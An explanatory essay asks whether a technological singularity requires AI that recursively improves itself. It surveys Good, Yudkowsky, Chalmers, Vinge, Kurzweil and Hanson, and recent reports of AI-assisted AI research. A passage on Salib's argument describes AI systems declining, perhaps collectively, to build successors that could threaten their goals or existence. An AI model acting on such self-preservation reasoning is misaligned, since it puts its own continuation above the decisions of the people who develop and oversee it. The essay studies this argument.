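# Does the Singularity Depend on Recursive Self-Improvement of AI?

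## What "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change becomes so fast, or so far beyond human understanding, that it causes a break in human history. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help make better AI systems, which are then better at making the next ones. Many writers treat this process as the cause of the singularity, which they think could not happen without it. A separate forecast is that until AI can improve itself, it should develop as other technologies have, through breakthroughs, hype and plateaus.

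Whether either claim is true depends a good deal on what the words mean, and people use both terms loosely.

### Three uses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" came into discussions of technology through a memorial article for John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory and helped to plan the first electronic computers. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He did not make clear which of the two men chose the word.

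Ulam's report of the conversation doesn't mention self-improving machines, although von Neumann did think about machines that build better machines. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) discusses this work on automata, which began in the late 1940s. Von Neumann held that an automaton below a critical size can build only automata simpler than itself. Above that size it can build more complex ones, and the process "can become explosive". The statistician I. J. Good supplied the link in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized the word "singularity", though not always with the same meaning.

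By 2009, "singularity" had at least nine meanings in the literature (Sandberg, *An overview of models of technological singularity*). Much of the confusion comes from treating three uses of the word as one.

One meaning of "singularity" is an event whose aftermath people cannot foresee beforehand, because change becomes so rapid or minds so far above ours appear. Sandberg calls this a "prediction horizon" and credits it to Vinge. Whether an event fits this definition depends partly on what forecasters are able to foresee.

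"Singularity" can also mean very fast growth, first in technology and then in the economy and society. Kurzweil is the usual representative of this use. Such growth could still be predictable. An economy that doubled every year along a smooth curve would be unprecedented, but its path would be easy to extrapolate. A single invention could also make the future hard to predict without speeding up growth in general.

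The last use is the mathematician's, a point where a quantity goes to infinity in finite time. Ordinary exponential growth never does this. Something that doubles every two years is 1,024 times larger after twenty years, and it is finite on every date anyone cares to name. To reach infinity the doublings themselves have to come faster and faster. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes an early example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computer speed doubles every two years of researchers' working time, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the total is

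2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which time infinitely many doublings have taken place.

Nobody needs to believe that growth will literally become infinite. Chalmers points out that the laws of physics forbid it, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought it plausible. Sandberg also complains, fairly, that some critics assume the mathematical meaning and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. When a growth equation reaches infinity at a finite date, the sensible reading is that it stops applying before then, though the changes just before it stops may still be drastic.

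Chalmers defines the "core sense" of the word differently, as an intelligence explosion brought about by Good's recursive mechanism. This suits a philosopher who wants to examine that mechanism, but it makes self-improving AI necessary for a singularity by definition. Whether a singularity needs self-improving AI is a real question only if "singularity" names an outcome, the break with the past, and leaves the cause open.

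### How developers improve a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a very large network of adjustable numbers, which are set during training. In the first stage of training, a program runs the network on an enormous amount of text and adjusts the numbers so that the network predicts the next word more accurately.

Later stages train the model on tasks. One method that now matters a great deal is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Salvaggio (2026) explains in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. Somebody has to write those problems, and the blogger invertedpassion (2026) describes an industry that does so in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*. To teach a model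 to handle a cross-border company buyout, for example, a firm hires an expert in such deals to build a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these practice environments.

A better model can come from more computing power, more or better data, or better algorithms, meaning the recipes for training. Economists measure progress in algorithms as algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that it improved by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, measured by the computing power needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

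Researchers find better recipes through experiments. They try a change on a small model, measure the result and carry what works over to a larger one. These experiments use computing power too, often a large part of what a company owns. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says that most progress between the rare big ideas is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

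AI can contribute to nearly every part of this process, but more to some parts than others. Favaro and Clark divide the work into engineering (writing code and overseeing training runs) and research (deciding what to try and interpreting the results). In engineering, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026. In research, they say, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it is much weaker at choosing which goals are worth pursuing. AI agents can also help build the practice environments that supply training material, as invertedpassion notes.

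Computing power can limit recursive self-improvement. A model can help its developers use their chips more efficiently, and Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports Google DeepMind's claim that one of its models made its own training more efficient. But making more chips requires factories, and running them requires electricity. Cunningham and colleagues add that if research ability and computing power for experiments are strong complements, meaning that neither achieves much without the other, more capable AI researchers will eventually have to wait for computers to become available.

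### Four grades of recursive self-improvement

Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and Cunningham and colleagues think he may have coined it, as an extension of Good's argument. They also observe that people have used it inconsistently ever since. The phrase has at least four different meanings.

The weakest is **self-aiding technology**, meaning any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones, and toolmakers use lathes to cut parts for better lathes. Cunningham and colleagues remark that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity would meet this definition.

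**AI assistance** is narrower. AI systems do part of the work of making their successors while people direct it. A simple example, from the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), is that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next. In a more advanced example from the same article, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

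**Full automation** removes human direction as well. AI systems choose the questions, design and run the experiments, train the next model and judge whether it is better. No company has done this with a frontier model, so the only examples are small and incomplete. Favaro and Clark describe one in which Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. This was not full automation, because people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

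Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI *could* do alone, as well and as cheaply as people, from research that it *does* do alone. Regulation or slow adoption might keep people in their jobs long after AI could do the work without them.

**Self-sustaining acceleration** means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power, regardless of whether people or AI systems do the work. In a laboratory with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips, acceleration is self-sustaining if the models take twelve months to double in some measure of ability, then nine months to double again, then seven. If the doublings take twelve months, then fifteen, then nineteen, the feedback exists but is fading. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI had not reached self-sustaining acceleration by September 2026, though the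 feedback was getting stronger.

It is tempting to read these as the rungs of a ladder, each leading to the next. The last two do not fit that picture. A company could hand all its research to AI and still see progress slow down, because each further improvement was harder to find than the last. Good took it for granted that this would not happen, and Cunningham and colleagues fault the argument on that ground. It also works the other way round: progress could accelerate on its own while some people stayed at their desks, as long as the company did not have to keep hiring more of them. An intelligence explosion, in the common meaning of a very rapid rise in machine intelligence produced by recursive self-improvement, needs strong feedback whether or not the last human researcher has left. (Cunningham and colleagues themselves keep that phrase for the strict case in which capabilities go to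 infinity.)

Because "recursive self-improvement" is used in four senses, people who agree about what is happening give opposite answers about whether it has begun. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, quoted in Transformer, said that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is already happening. Favaro and Clark, also at Anthropic, reserve the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote, "We are not there yet." Nothing suggests that they and Hubinger disagree about how much code Claude writes.

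Journalists have used "recursive self-improvement" in different senses within a single story. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies the term to AI that merely helps speed up AI research, and reports that Anthropic said it saw early signs of this. The same story includes Clark's forecast of better than even odds that a model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) says both that recursive self-improvement may already be under way and that true self-improving systems are still to come. OpenAI uses the term for AI that helps develop more capable AI and calls the stronger version "full RSI", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

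Two commentaries of 17 November 2026 illustrate the problem. Both start from a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The report attributed most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to the company's own use of AI. According to invertedpassion, this is a "crude form" of recursive improvement, already happening. Salvaggio notes that METR's estimate is subject to substantial uncertainty, and argues that skill at automatically checkable tasks such as coding does not amount to the abilities that a runaway process would need. They disagree in substance about where the trend leads, but their disagreement about whether recursive improvement has started is mostly about what the term means.

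Zhang and colleagues use yet another distinction, taken from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. "Weak" self-improvement makes a system better at its tasks within a fixed method, while "strong" self-improvement makes it better at improving itself. They place nearly all of today's language models in the weak class. AI researchers interviewed for The Attack Surface, a newsletter, accepted that AI can improve AI development but disagreed about whether the gains would compound, and how soon.

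### The dependence claim and the cycle claim

The *dependence claim* is that there can be no singularity unless AI systems improve their own design. Zhang and colleagues come close to it when they set out a causal chain in which recursive self-improvement drives an intelligence explosion, which leads to the singularity, the hypothesised end state. Their chain describes one way to reach a singularity, and the dependence claim adds that there is no other. The claim does not say that self-improvement would be enough to produce a singularity, so someone can accept it and still think one will never happen.

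The *cycle claim* is that until AI can improve itself, its progress should follow the usual technology pattern of breakthrough, hype and plateau. The claim does not cover what would happen after that.

The cycle claim and the dependence claim could each be true without the other. Suppose people keep directing AI research, with ever better AI tools, and the models improve year after year without stalling. Favaro and Clark sketch a future of this kind, in which AI does much of the development work, humans set the directions and judge the results, and the gains compound. In that case the cycle claim would be false, but the dependence claim could still be true if this progress never amounted to a break in history and only self-designing AI could cause one.

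Suppose that today's methods flatten out and AI stalls for decades, as the cycle claim predicts. A singularity might still arrive another way. Sandberg mentions brain emulation, the detailed copying of a human brain's workings into software, and argues that growth could become extremely rapid once skilled minds can be copied like files. If that led to a singularity, the dependence claim would be false, because the growth would come from the number of minds at work and none of them would need to redesign itself.

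The meaning of both claims also depends on the grade of self-improvement. If AI assistance is enough to count, the "until" condition in the cycle claim was met some years ago, and the claim no longer applies. If only full automation counts, the claim applies to today's AI and will keep applying until humans make no decisions in the process. The dependence claim is nearly trivial if self-aiding technology is enough, since almost all modern technology meets that standard. It is much stronger if it requires full automation, because it then rules out any singularity in which people still choose what the machines work on.

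## The case that a singularity requires AI that designs better AI

The reasoning behind the dependence claim goes back to I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once a machine was "good enough", people could put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. The version that most later writers quote is a single paragraph from his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Taken apart, it runs like this:

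1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to cooperate. Many writers leave out that proviso, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, includes it.

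The third step has a gap. By definition, the machine is a better designer than any human, but it might still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers closes the gap by observing that people designed the first such machine. If it can design a better machine than the best one people can design, and people designed it, then it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, which is a better designer than its own maker, and to each machine after that.

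Even after this repair, the argument establishes only that each machine in a sequence could make a better one. Good did not say how much better, or how quickly. He also moved, without comment, from what the machine could do to what would happen.

### An inventor that changes

Yudkowsky based the argument on a different claim, meant to explain why all earlier progress was slower than an intelligence explosion would be. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he begins by observing that intelligence has always been the source of technology. A technology that raises intelligence therefore improves the source of technology itself, which "closes the loop".

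Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that people reinvested the gains from agriculture, science and computers in further discoveries, but could not reinvest them in larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level neural algorithms. Today's chip designers have much the same kind of brain as the first farmers had. An AI could reinvest its gains in more hardware, faster hardware and better algorithms, each of which would change the system doing the inventing. Yudkowsky infers that an AI's abilities should therefore grow much faster than humanity's have.

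Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, makes the same distinction. He grants that computer scientists use ever better software tools to build better AI, but he denies that this is self-improvement in the full sense, because the scientists themselves "remain unenhanced". He applies the same test to machines. A system that buys more memory of the same kind does not get better at improving itself; to do that, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory.

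One can object that people have long been changing the inventor, with writing, mathematics and computers. The strength of this objection depends on what counts as the inventor. If it is the brain alone, Yudkowsky is right that people have been unable to change its machinery. But if the inventor is an engineer together with her software, it has been improving for decades, and an engineer whose assistant is an AI model improves whenever the model does. On that view, self-improving AI would be an extreme case of an old trend.

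Recursive self-improvement is also not enough by itself, because the gains can run out. Yampolskiy's example is a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. If it is run on its own source code, the first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain.

Yudkowsky borrows a number from nuclear physics, though he insists he is not arguing by analogy. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the chain reaction dies out. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first human-made critical reaction in Chicago in 1942 with a *k* of 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. For AI, the equivalent of *k* is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning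 how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. If the return is below 1, progress will "fizzle", because each small gain in performance requires a huge increase in computing. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy. If it is far above 1 and the returns come quickly, there is an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a high return comes from human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence did not become drastically harder to increase as it rose. He calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence also concerns natural selection, which changes genes without foresight, and the difficulty may rise more slowly or faster for engineers. Yudkowsky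 treats the size of the return as an open problem, which is much more cautious than Good's "unquestionably".

### From AI to superintelligence in three premises

Chalmers wanted an argument in which anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step failed. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

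1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

So there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every step of the argument is qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to create them.

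Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate it in software. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers made the evolutionary argument secondary, after Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck, and that any beings who wondered how likely it was to evolve would necessarily be among the lucky ones.

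The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Human reproduction produces intelligence, but there is no obvious way to extend it. Brain emulation has a similar limitation, because beyond some point, copying a brain more faithfully does not make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning looks much more promising. If a learning algorithm produces a human-level system, people can improve the algorithm or train for longer, and developers of frontier models already do both. This step is not recursive, since people could carry out all of it.

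The third premise introduces recursion. AI₁ is the first AI+ system, AI₀ is its maker, human or machine, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. If every system in the series can create a successor that is more intelligent by at least δ, then enough repetitions will lead to AI++. This condition rests on the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

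Chalmers regards this thesis as the crucial assumption, and he lists three ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit not far above ours, returns might diminish, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Against diminishing returns, he observes that small differences between human designers seem to go with large differences in what they design. Turing came up with the computer, for example, and an average person would not have. This example is weak evidence because it concerns the founding of a field, when the large discoveries were still there to make.

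Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some class of systems that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. His argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. It works for any ability that, as it increases, makes a system better at creating systems with that ability, provided other abilities that people care about increase with it. His example is programming, which might improve various kinds of reasoning as well. This version fits present-day AI fairly well. Salvaggio's doubt about skill at automatically checkable tasks would apply here, because programming ability could reinforce itself while the ability to choose a good research question lagged behind.

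### What the proportionality thesis adds

A small calculation shows how much depends on the proportionality thesis. It assumes that the best human designers score 100 for their ability to design intelligent systems, and that they build a machine that scores 110. In the first case, proportionality holds and every machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself. In the second, which uses Chalmers's figures for diminishing returns, the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5.

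| Generation | Every gain is 10 per cent | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

With steady gains, the forty-ninth generation is the first to pass 100 times the human score, which Chalmers suggests as one possible threshold for superintelligence. With halving gains, the score never reaches 122. Every machine in both columns designs a better machine than itself, forever, so Good's third step is true in both, but only steady gains produce an explosion.

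The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of ever smaller increases will approach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had already stipulated a minimum increase, δ, for every generation. That answers the formal objection, but the argument then depends entirely on the claim that increases of at least that size will continue.

At a talk Chalmers gave in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience applied the same reasoning to teaching. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Few people would expect one. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain would eventually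 shrink the gains. AI design may well differ from teaching in these respects, but the two arguments have the same form, so any reason to accept only the one about AI has to come from facts about AI.

The table leaves out time. If each generation took two years, the forty-nine generations in the first column would take 98 years, which is fast by historical standards but not an explosion. Chalmers therefore distinguishes an *intelligence explosion*, in which the designers get smarter, from a *speed explosion*, in which they get faster. He credits the second idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Either could happen without the other. Designers of fixed ability could run on ever faster chips, and smarter designers could still need two years per generation.

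Gains in intelligence and speed are far more powerful together. If each generation takes two years of the designers' own working time and produces a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast, the calendar time halves at each step, as in Yudkowsky's example of ever faster researchers. All forty-nine generations then fit into less than four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this generation time as the neglected variable in the subject.

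Chalmers can also appeal to speed if the proportionality thesis fails. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of brilliant people did in the five years of the Manhattan Project. He argues that such a being would be many levels beyond us even if its methods of thought were no better than theirs. But the designers get faster only if someone keeps making faster chips or finding ways to run the same software with less computation.

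### Whether the machines would do it

A separate literature discusses Good's move from "could" to "would". The usual defence is that greater ability helps with almost any goal, so a capable system that pursued a goal would try to improve itself. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that such a system would have reason not to, because a more capable successor would threaten it for the same reasons that people worry about more capable machines: the successor might pursue different goals, compete for resources and remove its maker. Salib allows readers to take his talk of what an AI wants or fears as metaphor.

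Salib gives the example of a system for making paper clips that builds a stronger system to collect steel. The stronger system then starts taking apart the hardware that the first one runs on. Giving the successor a copy of the original goal may not help, because if each system gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the successor is a stronger rival. Salib concludes that a system able to recognise the danger would not build a successor until it knew how to control the successor's goals, and he predicts that AI will plateau at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

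People at AI companies currently decide when to train the next model, so what AI systems want mostly doesn't affect that decision. Salib's argument matters more as AI systems take over the decision. Even then, they would have to resist self-improvement together, which he thinks they could do. Chalmers had already judged a lack of motivation to be the most likely thing to prevent a singularity. But he also noted that a single AI+ system might be enough to produce one, if it came first and greatly valued creating its successors.

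### From sufficient to necessary

If all these difficulties can be answered, AI that designs better AI is *sufficient* for superintelligence, so once the first exists, the second will follow. But the singularity depends on such AI only if it is *necessary*, meaning that superintelligence can't arise without it. A match dropped in dry hay is sufficient to start a barn fire, but it isn't necessary, because lightning can start one too.

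In his paragraph, Good describes what follows if someone builds an ultraintelligent machine. He doesn't claim there that nothing else could transform society as much. Yudkowsky warns readers not to confuse the intelligence explosion with a general economic or technological speedup. He says people often call that speedup a "Singularity", and it arises in many models that contain no smarter-than-human designer. In his 2007 essay, even the explosion itself doesn't require AI. People with computer links to their brains might use their improved intelligence to design better links, further increasing that intelligence. LessWrong's reference entry on the singularity also includes genetically altered humans.

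Other writers make self-improvement necessary by definition, as Chalmers does with his "core sense" of "singularity". In 2012 he concluded that greater-than-human intelligence alone "falls short of a full singularity". EA Forum's *Intelligence explosion* gives "singularity" as another name for an AI's rapid rise to superhuman ability through recursive self-improvement. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, builds self-improvement into the hypothesis to attack its assumptions about growth, and sets aside weaker economic claims. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, write that later authors called Good's explosion "the Singularity", citing Vinge and Kurzweil. Yudkowsky's own 2007 essay had treated Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas as logically distinct from Good's. These definitions may be convenient, but they can't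 show that a comparable break in history could not happen some other way.

The closest thing to an argument for necessity is in Chalmers's reply to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, because other sources of growth would eventually lead to superintelligence. One was the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores of about three points per decade. Chalmers replied that three centuries of this would add 90 points, enough to reach AI+ levels but nowhere near AI++. Economic and cultural development is more powerful, but by Hanson's own account it took about 100,000 years to produce a gain comparable to that from mouse to human, and Chalmers saw no reason to expect another within centuries. He had argued in 2010 that brain enhancement would probably be only a first stage, because a biological core limits the speed and design of whatever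 people add to it.

These are arguments by elimination, and a full case for the dependence claim would have to complete the list. It would need three premises:

1. Only intelligence far above the human level could cause a break in history.
2. People cannot design such intelligence without AI that contributes to the design.
3. No other route, such as enhanced or emulated brains, would get there.

The first is open to doubt even among people who expect an explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Some of that effect could come from vast numbers of human-level AI researchers working on medicine, materials and energy without ever designing a successor. Chalmers's one-second Manhattan Project raises the same difficulty, because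 its power comes from speed.

Salib rejects the second premise outright, writing that humans might create dangerous superintelligent AI without any help from AI. In the premise's favour, Chalmers doubts that a single extendible method would lead all the way from AI to AI++, and he expects more intelligent systems to find the new methods needed. But people found the existing methods, and he gives no reason why they should stop finding new ones at AI+. His argument is also in some tension with his second step, because the more extendible a method is, the further people can take it by themselves and the less they need the recursion. Yudkowsky's point that the human brain stays the same supports the premise better. If the problems keep getting harder and the people working on them don't change, progress should eventually falter, unless more researchers and better ordinary tools can compensate.

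Chalmers makes the third premise easier to defend by counting brains with implants, and even minds extended by external technology, as artificial. A sufficiently enhanced person is then an AI+ system, and a singularity brought about by enhanced people counts as one brought about by AI. Without that stipulation, a defender of the premise would have to show that each rival route is too slow or too limited, as Chalmers tried to do for the Flynn effect.

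Even if all three premises were true, it would follow only that AI must do part of the designing. People could still choose the goals, judge the results and do much of the work. The strongest form of the dependence claim is that a singularity requires full automation of AI design. Its defenders would also have to show that human involvement would slow the process enough to prevent a singularity.

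## The case that a singularity could come by other routes

The dependence claim is false if there is even one route to a singularity in which no AI system designs a better AI system. Several writers had sketched such routes by the 1990s. Most of them were describing what they took the singularity to be, not trying to refute anyone.

Yudkowsky sorted these descriptions into three schools in his 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, giving each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one. Kurzweil's *accelerating change* school holds that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when inventions such as AI will arrive. Vinge's *event horizon* school holds that technology will soon improve on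 human intelligence and make the future different in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, just as you couldn't predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing as well as Deep Blue. The *intelligence explosion* school, that of Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that intelligence produces technology that can increase intelligence, which in turn produces better technology. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence arrives.

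Someone could hold all three core claims, since they support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to 2099 and also expects smarter-than-human AI well before then. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, nobody can forecast what such minds will do. If the strong explosion claim is true, progress will outpace the old curve once the researchers think at the speed of transistors. Evidence for one school may therefore count against another, so the claim that a singularity depends on recursive self-improvement needs a separate test against each. Only the intelligence explosion has self-improvement at its core, and even there Yudkowsky's example involves a person designing a better brain implant rather than an AI improving itself.

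### Any mind greater than ours

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, caused by the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. He listed four ways to create them. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

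Only the first of these is AI in the usual sense. Vinge called work on networks and interfaces *intelligence amplification*, and thought it was very likely a much easier route than AI because human brains already contain solutions to the hardest problems. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also thought the Internet was advancing fastest of the projects he suggested and might bring on the singularity first.

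Vinge thought a singularity required superhuman intelligence, but he allowed that this intelligence could arise in more than one way. He wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that von Neumann, in the conversation Ulam reported, still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge expected only more technical advances than people could ever properly absorb.

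Vinge sides with the critics only in part, though. Later in the same paper he calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity, and he expects superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones at ever shorter intervals. Sandberg reads that passage as a restatement of Good. Vinge also describes how the singularity might fail to happen, with people unable to automate the complex work of designing hardware and computers no longer improving. But the threshold in his argument can be separated from the recursion. A biologist who produced a single superhuman mind would have crossed that threshold without any recursion. The recursion explains why so much would happen so quickly afterwards.

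Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended. Biological research has not produced such intelligence. Intelligence amplification has gone further, but it has increasingly merged with AI, the route Vinge contrasted it with, because the most powerful aid to an engineer's thinking is now an AI model.

### Acceleration across all technology

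Kurzweil's route starts long before computers. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, complains that people have always expected the future to resemble the present. His law, as Sandberg sets it out, has three parts:

1. In evolution, biological or technological, each stage supplies better methods for creating the next, so progress speeds up.
2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of growth itself grows.
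3. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually runs out, and a new one takes over.

On this view, AI is a product of this acceleration. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) cites Kurzweil's predictions that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they created.

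In Kurzweil's simplest model, knowledge and the pace of technology drive each other, which gives ordinary exponential growth. He then adds computing resources that also grow exponentially, and the result is double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially but the quantity is still finite on every date. For example, something that doubles once in the first decade, then two, four, eight and sixteen times in the following decades, is about two billion times its original size after fifty years. With one doubling per decade, it would be only 32 times larger.

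Kurzweil preferred double-exponential growth to growth that reaches a true infinity. In the *SingularityisNear Appendix* he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy, and says that the trends so far match a double exponential. Sandberg also quotes his theoretical argument that the Internet's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. Its total value therefore grows slightly faster than the number of users, which is enough to produce a double exponential but not an infinity.

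Sandberg identified a weakness in Kurzweil's model: computing resources grow at a fixed rate set outside the model, as if new knowledge did nothing to increase them. If knowledge had any such effect, the equations would go to infinity after all. Kurzweil's popular statements have a similar problem. According to *Appendix L*, a critique of his forecasts, he held that the achievements of the whole twentieth century would take only twenty years at the pace of the year 2000, and that the pace would double in fourteen years and again seven years later. If those intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would be infinite by 2028.

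The evidence for general acceleration is also thin. The forecaster Theodore Modis collected turning points in evolution and history and found that they best fitted an S-curve, with the present near its midpoint. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of turning points doubles every decade. Sandberg warns that such lists favour recent events because people remember them better. World economic output, a less subjective measure, grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, despite enormous technical change. If Kurzweil were right, the dependence claim would be false, because the acceleration would have begun before AI and would not depend on it, but that acceleration is hard to find in the recent past.

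### Cheap labour without cleverer machines

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the rate of economic growth rises in jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Others had fitted a single accelerating curve to the human population, which in one 1960 paper reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Hanson found that a curve of that type differed from his data by 10 per cent on average, while a series of three steady growth rates, one for each type of economy, differed by only 1.7 per cent.

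IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article Hanson wrote in 2008, presents a simpler version with rounder numbers.

| Economy | Doubling time, 1998 model | Doubling time, 2008 article |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years |
| Next, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | a week to a month |

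The two figures for industry differ because the 1998 model treats the present as the middle of a slow transition, with the economy still short of its full industrial speed. To project the next row, Hanson assumed that the coming speed-up would resemble an earlier one. Farming grew about 246 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. (The 2008 projection looks too short. A speed-up of 60 to 250 times, the range given there, would cut a 15-year doubling to between three weeks and three months. A week to a month fits the older figure of 6.3 years.)

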